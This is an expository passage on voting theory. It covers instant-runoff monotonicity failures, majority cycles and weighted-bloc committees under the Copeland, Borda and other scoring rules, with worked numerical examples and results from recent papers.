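French voters do not rank the candidates, so the election results show only whether the finalists could have changed. Keskin and colleagues found that they could have in eight of the ten presidential elections from 1965 to 2017. Using opinion polls and the political history, they judged it plausible that the change could have altered the winner in 2002 and 2007. In 2002, Chirac would have faced Jospin if Chirac had taken just over 0.68 points from Le Pen, but polls were split on who would have won. In 2007, polls mostly had the centrist François Bayrou beating the eventual winner, Nicolas Sarkozy, in a final between the two. But they would have met only if Sarkozy had taken 7.3 points from the Socialist Ségolène Royal, more than a quarter of her voters. The evidence is therefore weak on who would have won the new final in 2002 and on whether enough voters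 would have switched in 2007.

Ranked ballots allow a more direct test, because researchers can change some of them and recount. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) analysed 421 elections in the United States. It reports that the winner could have lost by moving up on some ballots in 1.6% of elections, and that a loser could have won by moving down in 1.1%. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) found five cases of the first kind and three of the second in a database of 361 American elections.

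*Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) covers a much larger set of ballots and found some kind of anomaly in 62 of 1,079 elections, or 5.7%. This figure is not comparable with the American rates, because all but 30 of the elections filled several seats at once and the total includes anomalies that a single-winner election cannot have, such as a losing candidate who would have won if there were fewer seats.

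The percentage also depends on which elections a study includes. McCune and Graham-Squire describe earlier work that found one failure, the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. That was 0.74% of all 135 elections, 2.7% of the 37 that went past the first round, and 7.7% of the 13 with three competitive candidates. Estimates from mathematical models vary in the same way. One set puts the rate at 1.76% to 4.51% of all three-candidate elections. Estimates start at 10% when all three candidates have more than a quarter of the first-place votes, and reach 51% when the three are almost tied. Many real elections have only two strong candidates and cannot meet the one-quarter condition, which accounts for much of the difference. The higher figures are more relevant for a committee of several similar-sized blocs.

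### The case for runoffs

Critics such as Felsenthal (2010), who calls instant runoff "highly paradoxical", argue that better procedures are available. FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV* replies that the winner loses because a rival's support falls and a stronger opponent takes that rival's place, not because of the extra votes. The example supports this, since *B* would still have dropped out if the bloc of 2 had stayed at home, and *C* would have won by 9 to 6. New voters who rank *A* first can never harm *A*, because they leave the order of *B* and *C* unchanged.

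This explains the failure but does not remove it. In a committee with a fixed number of votes, an option can gain first places only by taking them from others. Keskin and colleagues object that the failure makes it unclear whether a candidate should try to persuade more voters, and that objection still applies.

FairVote also argues that the usual examples are unrealistic. In the one it discusses, ten voters move their last choice to the top, skipping over their second. The criticism is fair there and also applies to the example with blocs of 42, 27 and 24. It does not apply to the bloc of 2 above, which only swaps its first and second choices.

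FairVote writes that there is "no evidence" that the failure has ever played a role in an instant-runoff election. Researchers have since examined ballots that make this claim hard to defend. McCune and Graham-Squire list five American elections with documented anomalies, from Burlington in 2009 to a school board election in Oakland in 2022. In most of them, a different set of ballots would have produced a perverse result, which does not show that anyone lost an election by gaining votes. But in the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, some voters got a worse result by voting. If they had stayed at home, a losing candidate they preferred to the winner would have won.

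FairVote's argument about strategy is stronger. To exploit the failure, supporters of *A* would have to vote for the weaker of two rivals to keep the stronger one out of the final. They would need to know how everyone else would vote, and if too many of them joined in, *A* could be eliminated. FairVote concedes that this tactic matters more in two-round elections, because voters can support the weak rival in the first round and return to their favourite in the second. The tactic is also easier for a disciplined bloc in a small committee than for a large electorate, since the bloc can often predict the other blocs' votes and can move exactly as many votes as it needs.

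In *The Australian Vote*, Morton (2025) defends instant runoff from Australian experience. He argues that every fair voting system produces some kind of paradox, and that instant runoff is used in real elections while the alternatives theorists prefer are not. He also points out that an option with a majority of first places always wins under instant runoff but can lose under the Borda rule. How much this matters depends on whether a majority should always prevail, which supporters of the Borda rule dispute.

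The failure also cannot affect a winner that would beat every other option in a direct vote. If some voters move that winner up, it keeps or gains first places while its rivals gain none, so it still reaches the final and beats whichever option it meets there. Gaining votes can therefore harm only a winner that would lose to, or tie with, an option eliminated in the first round, as *A* would lose to *C*. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods choose the same candidate in the overwhelming majority of real elections, which helps explain why there are so few documented failures.

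## Pairwise majority voting and majority cycles

In a pairwise contest, bloc weights matter only because they determine which option's supporters hold more than half the votes. An option wins with 51% just as it does with 99%, so a bloc can gain or lose votes without changing the winner of any contest until the combined share of some set of blocs crosses one half.

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican presidential primaries. A bloc of 40% ranks Trump, Kasich, Rubio, a bloc of 25% ranks Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and a bloc of 35% ranks Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, but Kasich is the Condorcet winner, beating Trump by 60 to 40 and Rubio by 75 to 25. If the two smaller blocs swap sizes, a runoff eliminates Kasich in the first round and Trump beats Rubio by 65 to 35. Kasich would still beat Trump by 60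 to 40 and Rubio by 65 to 35 in head-to-head votes. With these rankings, he remains the Condorcet winner as long as each of the other two blocs has less than half the weight, even if they have 49% each and his own supporters have 2%.

### Weight classes under the Copeland rule

Suppose that in two committees the same sets of blocs hold more than half the weight and the same sets hold exactly half. For any given rankings, every pairwise contest then has the same result in both committees. The Copeland rule uses only these results, so it elects the same option in both.

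Kurz and colleagues prove that the weight classes under Copeland voting do not depend on the number of options, so a vote on ten candidates has the same classes as a vote on two. If two weight distributions produce different Copeland winners for some profile with many options, at least one pairwise contest must have a different result, so the distributions would also differ in a vote on those two options alone. Conversely, if they differ in a vote on two options, they still differ after further options are added at the bottom of every ranking, because the new options lose to both of the original ones.

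For the same rankings, the Copeland rule always elects the same option with bloc weights (33,33,33) as with (49,49,1), because any two blocs outvote the third in both cases. Under plurality, these weights belong to different classes, (1,1,1) and (2,2,1) respectively.

The Copeland rule has 4 weight classes for three blocs, 9 for four, 27 for five and 138 for six. Plurality has far more for four or more blocs. The Copeland count also rises steeply eventually, reaching 9,425,479 for nine blocs, because many blocs can form many sets, some with close to half the total weight.

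The classes for four blocs show what crossing that line can do. Only three of the nine are free of ties:

- (1,0,0,0), in which one bloc is a dictator
- (1,1,1,0), in which any two of the three larger blocs win and the fourth never matters
- (2,1,1,1), in which the largest bloc needs one ally and the other three can win only by uniting

In the other six classes, some set of blocs holds exactly half the weight. For example, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the largest and smallest blocs together have 50%. If one percentage point moves from the second bloc to the first, they have 51% and the class becomes (2,1,1,1). If one point moves the other way, they have 49% and the class becomes (1,1,1,0). The smallest bloc has 10% of the votes in all three cases, but in the last it cannot affect any decision.

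### When three blocs produce a cycle

Three blocs with shares w1, w2 and w3 have the rankings *A*>*B*>*C*, *B*>*C*>*A* and *C*>*A*>*B*, respectively. Any bloc may be the largest. In each pairwise contest, two blocs vote against the third.

| Contest | Share in favour | Share against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* over *B* | w1 + w3 | w2 | 1 − 2·w2 |
| *B* over *C* | w1 + w2 | w3 | 1 − 2·w3 |
| *C* over *A* | w2 + w3 | w1 | 1 − 2·w1 |

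All three leads are positive, giving a majority cycle, exactly when every bloc has less than half the weight. These cases make up the middle quarter of the triangle of weight shares.

With weights in this region, most other combinations of rankings do not produce a cycle. Three blocs can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these profiles are cyclic, because two sets of three rankings produce a cycle and the blocs can divide each set among themselves in six ways. If every bloc chose its ranking at random, a cycle would arise 5.6% of the time. No cycle can arise if all the blocs see the options along a single scale, such as left to right, and prefer options nearer their own position.

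### How different rules break the cycle

Each option has one win in the cycle, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie, which is broken alphabetically. Most other rules that elect the Condorcet winner when one exists also use the size of each defeat.

- Minimax elects the option whose worst defeat is the smallest.
- Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts the pairwise results one at a time, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that would complete a cycle.
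- The Schulze rule, which the Wikimedia Foundation has used, compares chains of defeats as well as direct ones. Kurz and colleagues describe its winner as the option with the strongest chain of direct or indirect majority support.
- Split Cycle cancels the defeat with the smallest margin in every cycle and elects whatever is then undefeated. Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, study it together with the amount of weight that must change to unseat its winner.

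With three options, all four cancel the weakest defeat in the cycle. In the table, *A*'s only defeat is by 1 − 2·w1, *B*'s by 1 − 2·w2 and *C*'s by 1 − 2·w3, so the favourite of the largest bloc has the narrowest defeat and wins. Plurality and Kemeny's rule elect the same option.

The Borda rule compares each bloc's weight with one third, whereas pairwise majority voting compares it with one half. *A*'s Borda lead over *B* is w1 + w3 − 2·w2, where w2 counts twice because bloc 2 places *C* between them. Since the weights add up to 1, this lead equals 1 − 3·w2. Similarly, *B* leads *C* by 1 − 3·w3 and *C* leads *A* by 1 − 3·w1.

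The table compares the rules at three divisions of the votes.

| Rule | What decides the winner | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | No bloc has half | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, Kemeny | Largest bloc | *A* | *A* | *A* |
| Plurality | Largest bloc | *A* | *A* | *A* |
| Plurality with a runoff | Smallest bloc | *A* | *A* | *C* |
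| Borda | Each weight against one third | *B* | *A* | *A* |
| Antiplurality | Smallest bloc | *B* | *B* | *A* |

With bloc weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, *B* has a Borda score of 1.10 to *A*'s 1.05 and *C*'s 0.85. Bloc 1 ranks *B* second while bloc 2 ranks *A* last, which outweighs *A*'s lead in first places. If 0.02 moves from bloc 2 to bloc 3, bloc 2 falls below one third and *A* wins by 1.07 to 1.06. The winner under every other rule in the table stays the same. Borda and the rules that cancel the weakest defeat choose different winners for one third of the weight distributions that produce a cycle.

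In the last column the runoff's final is between *A* and *C*, and the smallest bloc prefers *C*, which wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

Whichever option wins, a majority prefers one of the others. With blocs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, this majority is 60% if *A* wins, 65% if *B* wins and 75% if *C* wins. The argument for cancelling the weakest defeat is that it overrules the smallest of these majorities. Supporters of the Borda count reply that 35% of the voters put *A* last and only 25% put *B* last, so considering one pairwise contest at a time leaves out relevant information.

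### Equal Copeland classes, different winners

Because these methods use the size of the defeats, they can distinguish between weights that the Copeland rule treats as equivalent. Kurz and colleagues illustrate this with Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Weights of (6,4,3) and (4,4,2) are equivalent for two options, since no bloc has half the votes in either committee. Suppose the blocs rank *c*>*a*>*b*, *a*>*b*>*c* and *b*>*c*>*a*, so that *a* again beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. With weights of (6,4,3), *c* wins with 15 Borda points, against 14 for *a* and 10 for *b*. With weights of (4,4,2), *a* wins with 12, against 10 for *c* and 8 for *b*.

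The same two committees also elect different options under minimax and Kemeny's rule, for a simpler reason. In the first, bloc 1 is the largest and its favourite, *c*, wins. In the second, blocs 1 and 2 are equally large, so *a* and *c* tie and the alphabetical tie-break elects *a*. For three blocs and three options, the rules that cancel the weakest defeat have the same thresholds as plurality, which are the points where a bloc reaches one half and where the two largest blocs become equal. These rules are more sensitive to weights than Copeland but much less sensitive than Borda.

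The four rules that cancel weak defeats can also disagree with each other when there are more than three options, because several cycles may then overlap. Split Cycle may not eliminate any options. In one four-option example from Döring and Peters, all the defeats have the same margin and each belongs to some cycle, so Split Cycle cancels them all and all four options win.

### Why one third is special for these rankings

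Borda's threshold of one third is the only one that never produces a cycle from the three rankings. Suppose a rule places *A* above *B* when w2 is below some threshold t, *B* above *C* when w3 is below t, and *C* above *A* when w1 is below t. Three equal blocs then create a cycle if t is more than one third, and the reverse cycle if t is less than one third. If t is exactly one third, equal blocs tie, and any other division of the votes puts at least one weight above t and at least one below it, which rules out a cycle.

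Maskin derives a rule of this form from general conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. If an option rises in some rankings, it must not fall in the result, and it must win any tie it was in. The last condition weakens the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two options in the result to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Maskin also lets it depend on how many other options each voter places between them. In the cyclic profile, everyone who prefers *A* to *B* ranks them next to each other, and everyone who prefers *B* to *A* places *C* between them, so the order of *A* and *B* in the result can depend only on w2. Equal blocs must produce a tie by symmetry, which fixes the threshold at one third.

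The rules that cancel the weakest defeat violate even this weaker condition. With shares of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, bloc 1 is the largest and the result is *A*>*B*>*C*. With shares of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34, bloc 2 is the largest and the result is *B*>*C*>*A*. In both cases 36% of the voters rank *B* above *A* with *C* between them, and the other 64% rank *A* just above *B*, yet the first result puts *A* above *B* and the second puts *B* above *A*.

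Maskin argues that the number of options a voter ranks between two others is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Someone with no prior reason to treat the options differently would expect a voter's preference between *A* and *B* to be stronger if the voter ranks *C* between them. This supports letting the gap in ranking count, but it holds only on average, and a particular voter may rank *C* between two options they consider almost equally good. Someone who thinks a contest between *A* and *B* should depend only on which of the two each voter prefers can accept Maskin's theorem and reject its premise.

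Maskin's result is for a continuum of voters but does not depend on that assumption. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) proves that for any finite number of voters using the three cyclic rankings, only three rules treat voters and options equally and satisfy Maskin's independence condition: Borda, Borda in reverse, and a permanent tie. Of these, only Borda respects unanimous preferences.

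When voters may use all six rankings of three options, other rules satisfy the same conditions. Gendler constructs one by dividing the voters into the two cyclic sets and multiplying each voter's Borda points by 2 plus the share of all voters who are in that voter's set. In an example with 31 voters, 19 rank the first option one place above the second, 4 rank it one place below, and 8 rank it two places below. The second option wins under Borda by 4 + 16 − 19 = 1 point. The 19 and the 8 belong to the same cyclic set, where the first option leads by 19 − 16 = 3 points, and the 4 belong to the other, where it trails by 4. Multiplying by 2 + 27/31 and 2 + 4/31 turns the lead into 8.61 and the deficit into 8.52, so the first option wins under Gendler's rule.

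Maskin excludes this rule by requiring that if separate groups all reach the same complete ranking without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first when they vote together. Most voting methods satisfy this consistency condition. With more than three options, it seems unnecessary to exclude the rule separately, because *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of Maskin's theorem for finite numbers of voters in which the only remaining rules are Borda and one that always gives a tie.

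Equal treatment of voters is a substantial assumption when voters form blocs. It holds if every vote counts the same and a bloc is just a group of identical ballots, as in a weighted committee. It fails if votes are counted by constituency, because a group concentrated in one place can be more powerful than an equally large group spread over many. *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (Gendler, 2024) allows such differences between groups as long as no individual voter has a special position. If the number of voters is a multiple of three, Borda and its trivial variants are still the only possible rules for the cyclic rankings. For other numbers of voters, different rules exist from 11 voters upwards, but they stay close to Borda. Whenever the Borda scores of two options differ by more than one point, a rule that also responds positively to votes agrees with Borda more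 than 96% of the time, and Gendler conjectures that it always does.

These theorems support Borda only for a very particular set of rankings, or for committees that accept Maskin's independence condition in general. *Exploring Weak Strategy-Proofness in Voting Theory* (2020) instead requires equal treatment, respect for unanimity and a limited form of resistance to voters who misreport their rankings. On the three cyclic rankings, Borda is the only rule that meets these conditions. No rule meets them on any larger set that contains those three, and only Condorcet's rule does on the other sets the theorem covers.

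### Higher quotas

A committee can also prevent cycles by requiring more than a simple majority for one option to beat another. Suppose X beats Y only if the blocs that rank X higher hold more than a quota q of the votes. In the cyclic profile, the three winning sides have shares of w1 + w3, w1 + w2 and w2 + w3. Each bloc is on two of the three sides, so these shares add up to 2 and cannot all be greater than two thirds. With three options, no cycle can occur if the quota is two thirds or more.

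The same reasoning applies to m options. A ballot can agree with at most m − 1 of the m defeats in a cycle, since a ranking that agreed with all of them would place an option above itself. The average support for these defeats is therefore at most (m − 1)/m, and at least one of them has no more than that. Shorter cycles have a lower limit, so requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the votes for a defeat rules out all cycles. This threshold is 75% for four options, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A cycle reaches the limit when m equal blocs rank the options in the same circular order, each starting one place further round, because every defeat in the cycle then has exactly (m − 1)/m of the votes.

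A committee with few blocs can prevent cycles with a lower quota. The largest of three blocs has at least a third of the weight, so the other two together hold at most two thirds. If a win requires more than two thirds, every winning side must include the largest bloc. A cycle would then require that bloc's own ranking to be circular, which is impossible. The same argument holds for any number of options, and with n blocs a win must require more than (n − 1)/n of the weight.

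The Nakamura number gives an exact condition for cycles under any weights and quota. A winning set is a set of blocs with enough combined weight to meet the quota, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning sets that have no bloc in common. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that no profile produces a cycle if and only if there are fewer options than this number. A cycle over m options needs m winning sets, one for each defeat. If they all shared a bloc, that bloc would have to agree with every defeat, so its own preferences would be cyclic.

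For stockholders with 6, 5 and 2 million shares and a quota of one half, any two holders form a winning set. Any two of these pairs share a holder, but no holder is in all three, so the Nakamura number is 3 and a vote on three options can cycle. If the quota is two thirds, every winning set includes the two largest holders, so the Nakamura number is infinite and no number of options can produce a cycle. Four equal blocs are a special case under simple majority. A winning set must contain at least three of them, and it takes four such sets to leave no bloc in common, so the Nakamura number is 4 and a vote on three options cannot cycle.

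Raising the quota just far enough to end a particular cycle gives the same winner as minimax. At shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, *A* beats *B* with 65% support, *B* beats *C* with 75%, and *C* beats *A* with 60%. A quota of 60% removes *C*'s win over *A* and leaves only *A* undefeated. A quota of two thirds also removes *A*'s win over *B*, leaving both *A* and *B* undefeated.

Higher quotas leave more contests undecided. In the hiring committee with blocs of 6, 5 and 3 members, simple majority settles all ten contests between the five candidates and makes *c* the Condorcet winner. A quota of two thirds requires at least 10 of the 14 votes, and blocs 1 and 2 are the only pair that can reach this. They agree only that *d* is better than *e*, so the other nine contests are undecided and four candidates are undefeated. At 80%, the general limit for five options, no contest has a winner. If the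 options include a status quo, an undecided contest favours it in practice, so the committee gives up neutrality between options to avoid cycles.

The limits above allow for every possible combination of rankings, but a lower quota may be enough for realistic preferences. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) that a quota of 64% guarantees an undefeated option, however many options there are, under three conditions. Options are positions in a space with one or more policy dimensions, voters prefer positions closer to their own ideal, and the density of ideal points is concave, which excludes separate clusters of voters. The position at the average of all the ideal points is then undefeated. With d dimensions the required quota is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, which is 50% for one dimension, 56% for two, and never more than about 63.2%.

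A committee of a few blocs violates the last condition because its votes are concentrated at a few points. Suppose three equal blocs have ideal points at the corners of a triangle. Every position lies off at least one side of the triangle, and moving it perpendicularly towards that side brings it closer to the ideal points of the two blocs at the ends of the side. Those two blocs hold 66.7% of the votes, so every position loses to some other position even with a quota of 64%.

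### Losing by gaining weight

Under rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, extra votes can make the result worse for the bloc that receives them. Kurz and colleagues point out that this is possible exactly when a rule has the no-show paradox, in which some voters would get a better result by not voting. This is because adding weight to a bloc has the same effect as adding voters who share its ranking.

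Under the Copeland rule, a bloc can get a worse result after gaining votes, even when the gain ends another bloc's dictatorship. In the cyclic profile with blocs of 3, 2 and 6 votes, the last bloc has a majority of the 11 votes and elects *C*, the second choice of bloc 2. If bloc 2 gains two votes, the last bloc has only 6 of 13. A majority cycle appears, all three options tie, and *A* wins the alphabetical tie-break, although bloc 2 ranks it last.

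With three options, it is reasonable to blame the tie-breaking convention for this, since minimax would have elected *C* both times. Hervé Moulin proved in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (1988) that minimax with a fixed tie-break avoids the paradox for three options, but that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can avoid it. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later lowered the threshold to 12 voters and showed that this is the minimum.

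This happens under minimax in an example with four blocs and no ties. Bloc 1 ranks *A*>*B*>*C*>*D* and grows from 3 votes to 5. The other blocs stay the same size, with 4 votes for *B*>*D*>*C*>*A*, 3 for *C*>*B*>*D*>*A* and 5 for *D*>*C*>*A*>*B*.

| Contest | Bloc 1 has 3 votes | Bloc 1 has 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
| *A* against *B* | 8–7 | 10–7 |
| *A* against *C* | 3–12 | 5–12 |
| *A* against *D* | 3–12 | 5–12 |
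| *B* against *C* | 7–8 | 9–8 |
| *B* against *D* | 10–5 | 12–5 |
| *C* against *D* | 6–9 | 8–9 |

At first, *A*'s worst defeat is by 9 votes, *B*'s by 1, *C*'s by 3 and *D*'s by 5, so *B* wins. After bloc 1 gains two votes, *A*'s is by 7, *B*'s by 3, *C*'s by 1 and *D*'s by 7, so *C* wins. The new votes count for *A* against *B*, which makes *B*'s worst defeat larger, and for *C* against *D*, which makes *C*'s smaller. Bloc 1 now gets its third choice instead of its second, so it would do better to leave the two votes unused.

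The Schulze rule also switches from *B* to *C* in this example. Ranked pairs elects *B* both times, and Split Cycle goes from *B* alone to a tie between *B* and *C*. Moulin's theorem implies that ranked pairs fails for some other profile, so a committee cannot avoid the problem by choosing among these rules.

Under scoring rules, extra votes never hurt the bloc that casts them. Each extra vote adds at least as many points to a higher-ranked option as to a lower-ranked one, so an option that the bloc ranks below the current winner can never overtake it. A committee that wants this guarantee therefore has to accept that it will sometimes reject a Condorcet winner.

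## The Borda count and other point-based rules

Under the Borda rule, extra votes can change the winner at bloc sizes where they would not under plurality or the Copeland rule. Suppose stockholders 1, 2 and 3 hold 6, 5 and 2 million shares and rank three candidates *a*>*c*>*b*, *b*>*c*>*a* and *b*>*a*>*c*, respectively. Holders of 7 of the 13 million shares rank *b* first, so *b* wins under plurality and pairwise majority. With these rankings, *a* can win under either rule only if holder 1 has at least half of the votes. Under Borda, *a* and *b* tie at 14 million points, *c* has 11 million, and *a* wins the alphabetical tie-break. If holder 1 sells a single share to holder 2, *b* wins.

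Options *a* and *b* tie because holders 1 and 2 rank *c* between *a* and *b*, so their shares count twice, while those of holder 3 count once. The lead of *a* over *b* is 2·6 − 2·5 − 2 = 0, compared with 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 in a pairwise vote. The Borda lead, and the weights at which it is zero, depend on where each holder ranks *c*.

### Weights that four profiles fix exactly

Only holdings in the ratio 6:5:2 produce the same Borda winners as holdings of 6, 5 and 2 million in all 216 profiles. Four of these profiles are enough to prove this. In the proof, w1, w2 and w3 denote the three holdings.

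- If the holders rank *a*>*c*>*b*, *b*>*c*>*a* and *b*>*a*>*c*, then *a* and *b* tie at 14 and *a* wins. To preserve this, 2·w1 must be at least 2·w2 + w3.
- If *a* and *b* swap places in all three rankings, they tie again and *a* wins again, this time with the support of holders 2 and 3. That requires 2·w1 to be at most 2·w2 + w3.
- If the holders rank *b*>*a*>*c*, *a*>*c*>*b* and *b*>*c*>*a*, then *a* and *b* tie at 16 and *a* wins. That requires 2·w2 to be at least w1 + 2·w3.
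- If *a* and *b* swap places here too, 2·w2 must be at most w1 + 2·w3.

These conditions give 2·w1 = 2·w2 + w3 and 2·w2 = w1 + 2·w3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives w1 = 3·w3, and then w2 = 2.5·w3. The weight class therefore contains only multiples of (6,5,2), which all correspond to a single point in the triangle of weight shares.

Four other profiles determine the class of (5,2,1), which has only one equation, w1 = 2·w2 + w3, together with w2 > w3 > 0. In terms of vote shares, the class is the line segment from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), without its end points. A committee can move along the segment only if several weights change together. For example, if bloc 3 stays the same size, bloc 1 must gain two votes for every vote that bloc 2 gains.

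A class that covers an area is defined only by inequalities, so every weight in it can change slightly without changing the outcome. One such class contains (3,2,0), where bloc 3 has no votes. The smallest nonzero lead that blocs 1 and 2 can produce between two options is either w1 − w2 or 2·w2 − w1, and bloc 3 can change a lead by at most 2·w3. If both differences are greater than 2·w3, bloc 3 never affects the winner. With weights of (9,6,1), both differences are 3 and 2·w3 is 2, so bloc 3 is powerless although it holds 6% of the votes. A bloc that is powerless in this way must hold less than one eleventh of the votes, a share it can approach at weights close to (6,4,1).

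*Weighted Scoring Committees* includes a map of all 51 Borda classes for three blocs and three options. It only needs to show the sixth of the triangle where w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3, because the other five parts are the same with the blocs relabelled. Eight lines cross this part and divide it into 16 areas, 22 line segments and 13 points.

Lines and points take up no area, but whole-number weights often fall on them. There are 12 ways to divide 12 votes among three blocs of at least one vote each, ignoring order, and 9 of them fall on a line or a point. With 13 votes, only 3 of the 14 ways do. If the total is odd and not a multiple of three, no whole-number weights fall on the lines where a bloc has exactly one half, one third or two thirds of the votes.

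### The weight that makes a bloc a dictator

A bloc with more than half the votes is a dictator under plurality and pairwise majority, but not necessarily under Borda. Suppose a bloc with share w ranks option A first among m options. A does worst if everyone else ranks it last, which leaves it with (m − 1)·w points. Its most dangerous rival is then an option that the bloc ranks second and everyone else ranks first, with (m − 2)·w + (m − 1)·(1 − w) points. A wins if

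w > (m − 1)·(1 − w), which simplifies to w > (m − 1)/m.

The threshold is two thirds for three options, three quarters for four and 90% for ten. Eyal Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan calculated it in 2002, along with the thresholds for other scoring rules. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2018) extended the calculation to groups that share several favourites.

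Because the threshold rises with the number of candidates, a bloc can lose its dictatorship when another candidate enters. Suppose a bloc of 7 ranks *a*>*b*>*c* and a bloc of 3 ranks *b*>*c*>*a*. The larger bloc has more than two thirds of the votes, and *a* wins by 14 points to 13. If *d* enters and both blocs rank it directly below *c*, the rankings become *a*>*b*>*c*>*d* and *b*>*c*>*d*>*a*. Now *b* wins by 23 to 21, although neither bloc ranks *d* higher than third.

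Blocking an option takes less weight than electing one. With m options, the average Borda score is (m − 1)/2 points per vote. An option that more than half of the voters put last scores below this average, so it cannot win. The blocking threshold is therefore one half for any number of options.

Kondratev and Nesterov describe this combination as protection for minorities, because a bare majority can keep out the option it likes least but cannot impose its favourite. Of the rules they compare, instant runoff gives a majority the most power to do both. Their thresholds assume that all the other voters oppose the bloc as effectively as possible, so a bloc below the dictator threshold can still win most of its decisions.

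### Changing the points for second place

Committees sometimes use a point scale without calling it a voting rule. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2024) note that adding up independent interviewers' scores for job applicants is similar to the Borda rule. Some scales have unequal steps, such as that of the Eurovision Song Contest, which gives 12, 10 and 8 points for the first three places and one point less for each place after that.

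For three options, any scoring rule is equivalent to giving 1 point for first place, s points for second place and 0 for last, with s between 0 and 1. Plurality has s = 0, Borda has s = ½ and antiplurality has s = 1. In the worst case for a bloc with share w, its favourite gets w points and a rival gets s·w + 1 − w. The bloc is therefore a dictator if w > 1/(2 − s).

The blocking threshold comes from a similar calculation. An option that the bloc ranks last can get at most 1 − w points. The three options share 1 + s points per vote, so the winner must have at least (1 + s)/3. The bloc's last choice therefore cannot win if w is greater than (2 − s)/3. This threshold is above one half when s is below ½, but any bloc with more than half the votes can block its last choice, because its favourite gets at least w points, which is more than 1 − w.

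| Points for second place (s) | Dictator above | Can block its last choice above | Part of the triangle where some bloc is a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 50% | 59% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 40% | 8% |
| 1 (antiplurality) | no bloc | 33% | 0% |

As s rises, the corners of the triangle, where one bloc decides everything, shrink. Kurz and colleagues call the resulting decisions more "inclusive". Under antiplurality, even a bloc with all the votes is not a dictator, because it gives one point each to its first and second choices and the tie between them is broken alphabetically.

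*Weighted Scoring Committees* gives an example in which the winner changes twice as s increases, while the weights stay at 6, 4 and 3. The blocs rank *b*>*c*>*a*, *a*>*c*>*b* and *a*>*b*>*c*. The scores are

- *a*: 4 + 3 = 7
- *b*: 6 + 3s
- *c*: 6s + 4s = 10s

Candidate *b* overtakes *a* when 6 + 3s > 7, which means s > 1/3. Candidate *c* overtakes *b* when 10s > 6 + 3s, which means s > 6/7. Under Borda, s = 1/2, so *b* wins with 7.5 points to 7 for *a* and 5 for *c*.

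Candidate *a* has 7 of the 13 first-place votes, or 54%. By the dictator formula, a bloc of that size is certain to win only while s is below 1/7. Here *a* keeps winning until s reaches 1/3, because only 3 of its 7 supporters rank *b* second. If all 7 did, *b* would have 6 + 7s points to *a*'s 7 and would overtake *a* once s passed 1/7.

### Searching for every weight class

One class can be found by hand, but finding all of them takes a computer. For a given set of weights, a voting rule can be written as a table that lists the winner for each profile. Two sets of weights belong to the same class if they produce the same table, up to relabelling. Three blocs and three options give 216 profiles and therefore 3²¹⁶ conceivable tables, more than 10¹⁰³, but only a few of these can come from weights.

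Kurz and colleagues test whether any bloc weights produce a given table under the rule by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose solutions must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the weights. For each profile, the winner in the table must have at least as many points as every option later in the alphabet, and at least one point more than every earlier option. Among the weights that meet these constraints, the program finds those with the smallest sum, such as (5,2,1), which are the smallest representative of their class. If no weights meet the constraints, the rule cannot produce the table.

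Testing all the tables one at a time is impossible, so the search uses a branch-and-cut algorithm, which builds them up profile by profile.

1. List every profile and, for each one, the options that could win it under some set of weights.
2. Start with the first profile and keep a separate partial table for each possible winner.
3. Extend every partial table by each possible winner of the next profile, and use the integer program to check whether any weights fit all the entries so far.
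4. Discard the partial tables that no weights fit, and repeat until all the profiles have an entry.

Discarding a partial table also discards all of its completions. For example, no scoring rule can elect an option that every bloc ranks last, so a single entry with such an option as the winner rules out 3²¹⁵ tables. The tables that remain at the end are exactly the ones that some weights produce.

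The search still needs a lot of memory and time. Kurz and colleagues used eight processor cores with 128 gigabytes of memory, and several cases ran for more than six months. Where the algorithm needed too much memory, they tried weights in order of increasing total and kept every set that produced a new table. This method gives only a lower bound, because a larger total might produce another table. For three blocs and five options, they found 2,251 Borda classes. They conjecture that this number is exact, since the search had gone a long time without finding a new class.

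| Blocs | Options | Borda | Plurality | Antiplurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 51 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 505 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | at least 2,251 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5,255 | 34 | 19 |
| 5 | 3 | more than 1,153,448 | 852 | 263 |

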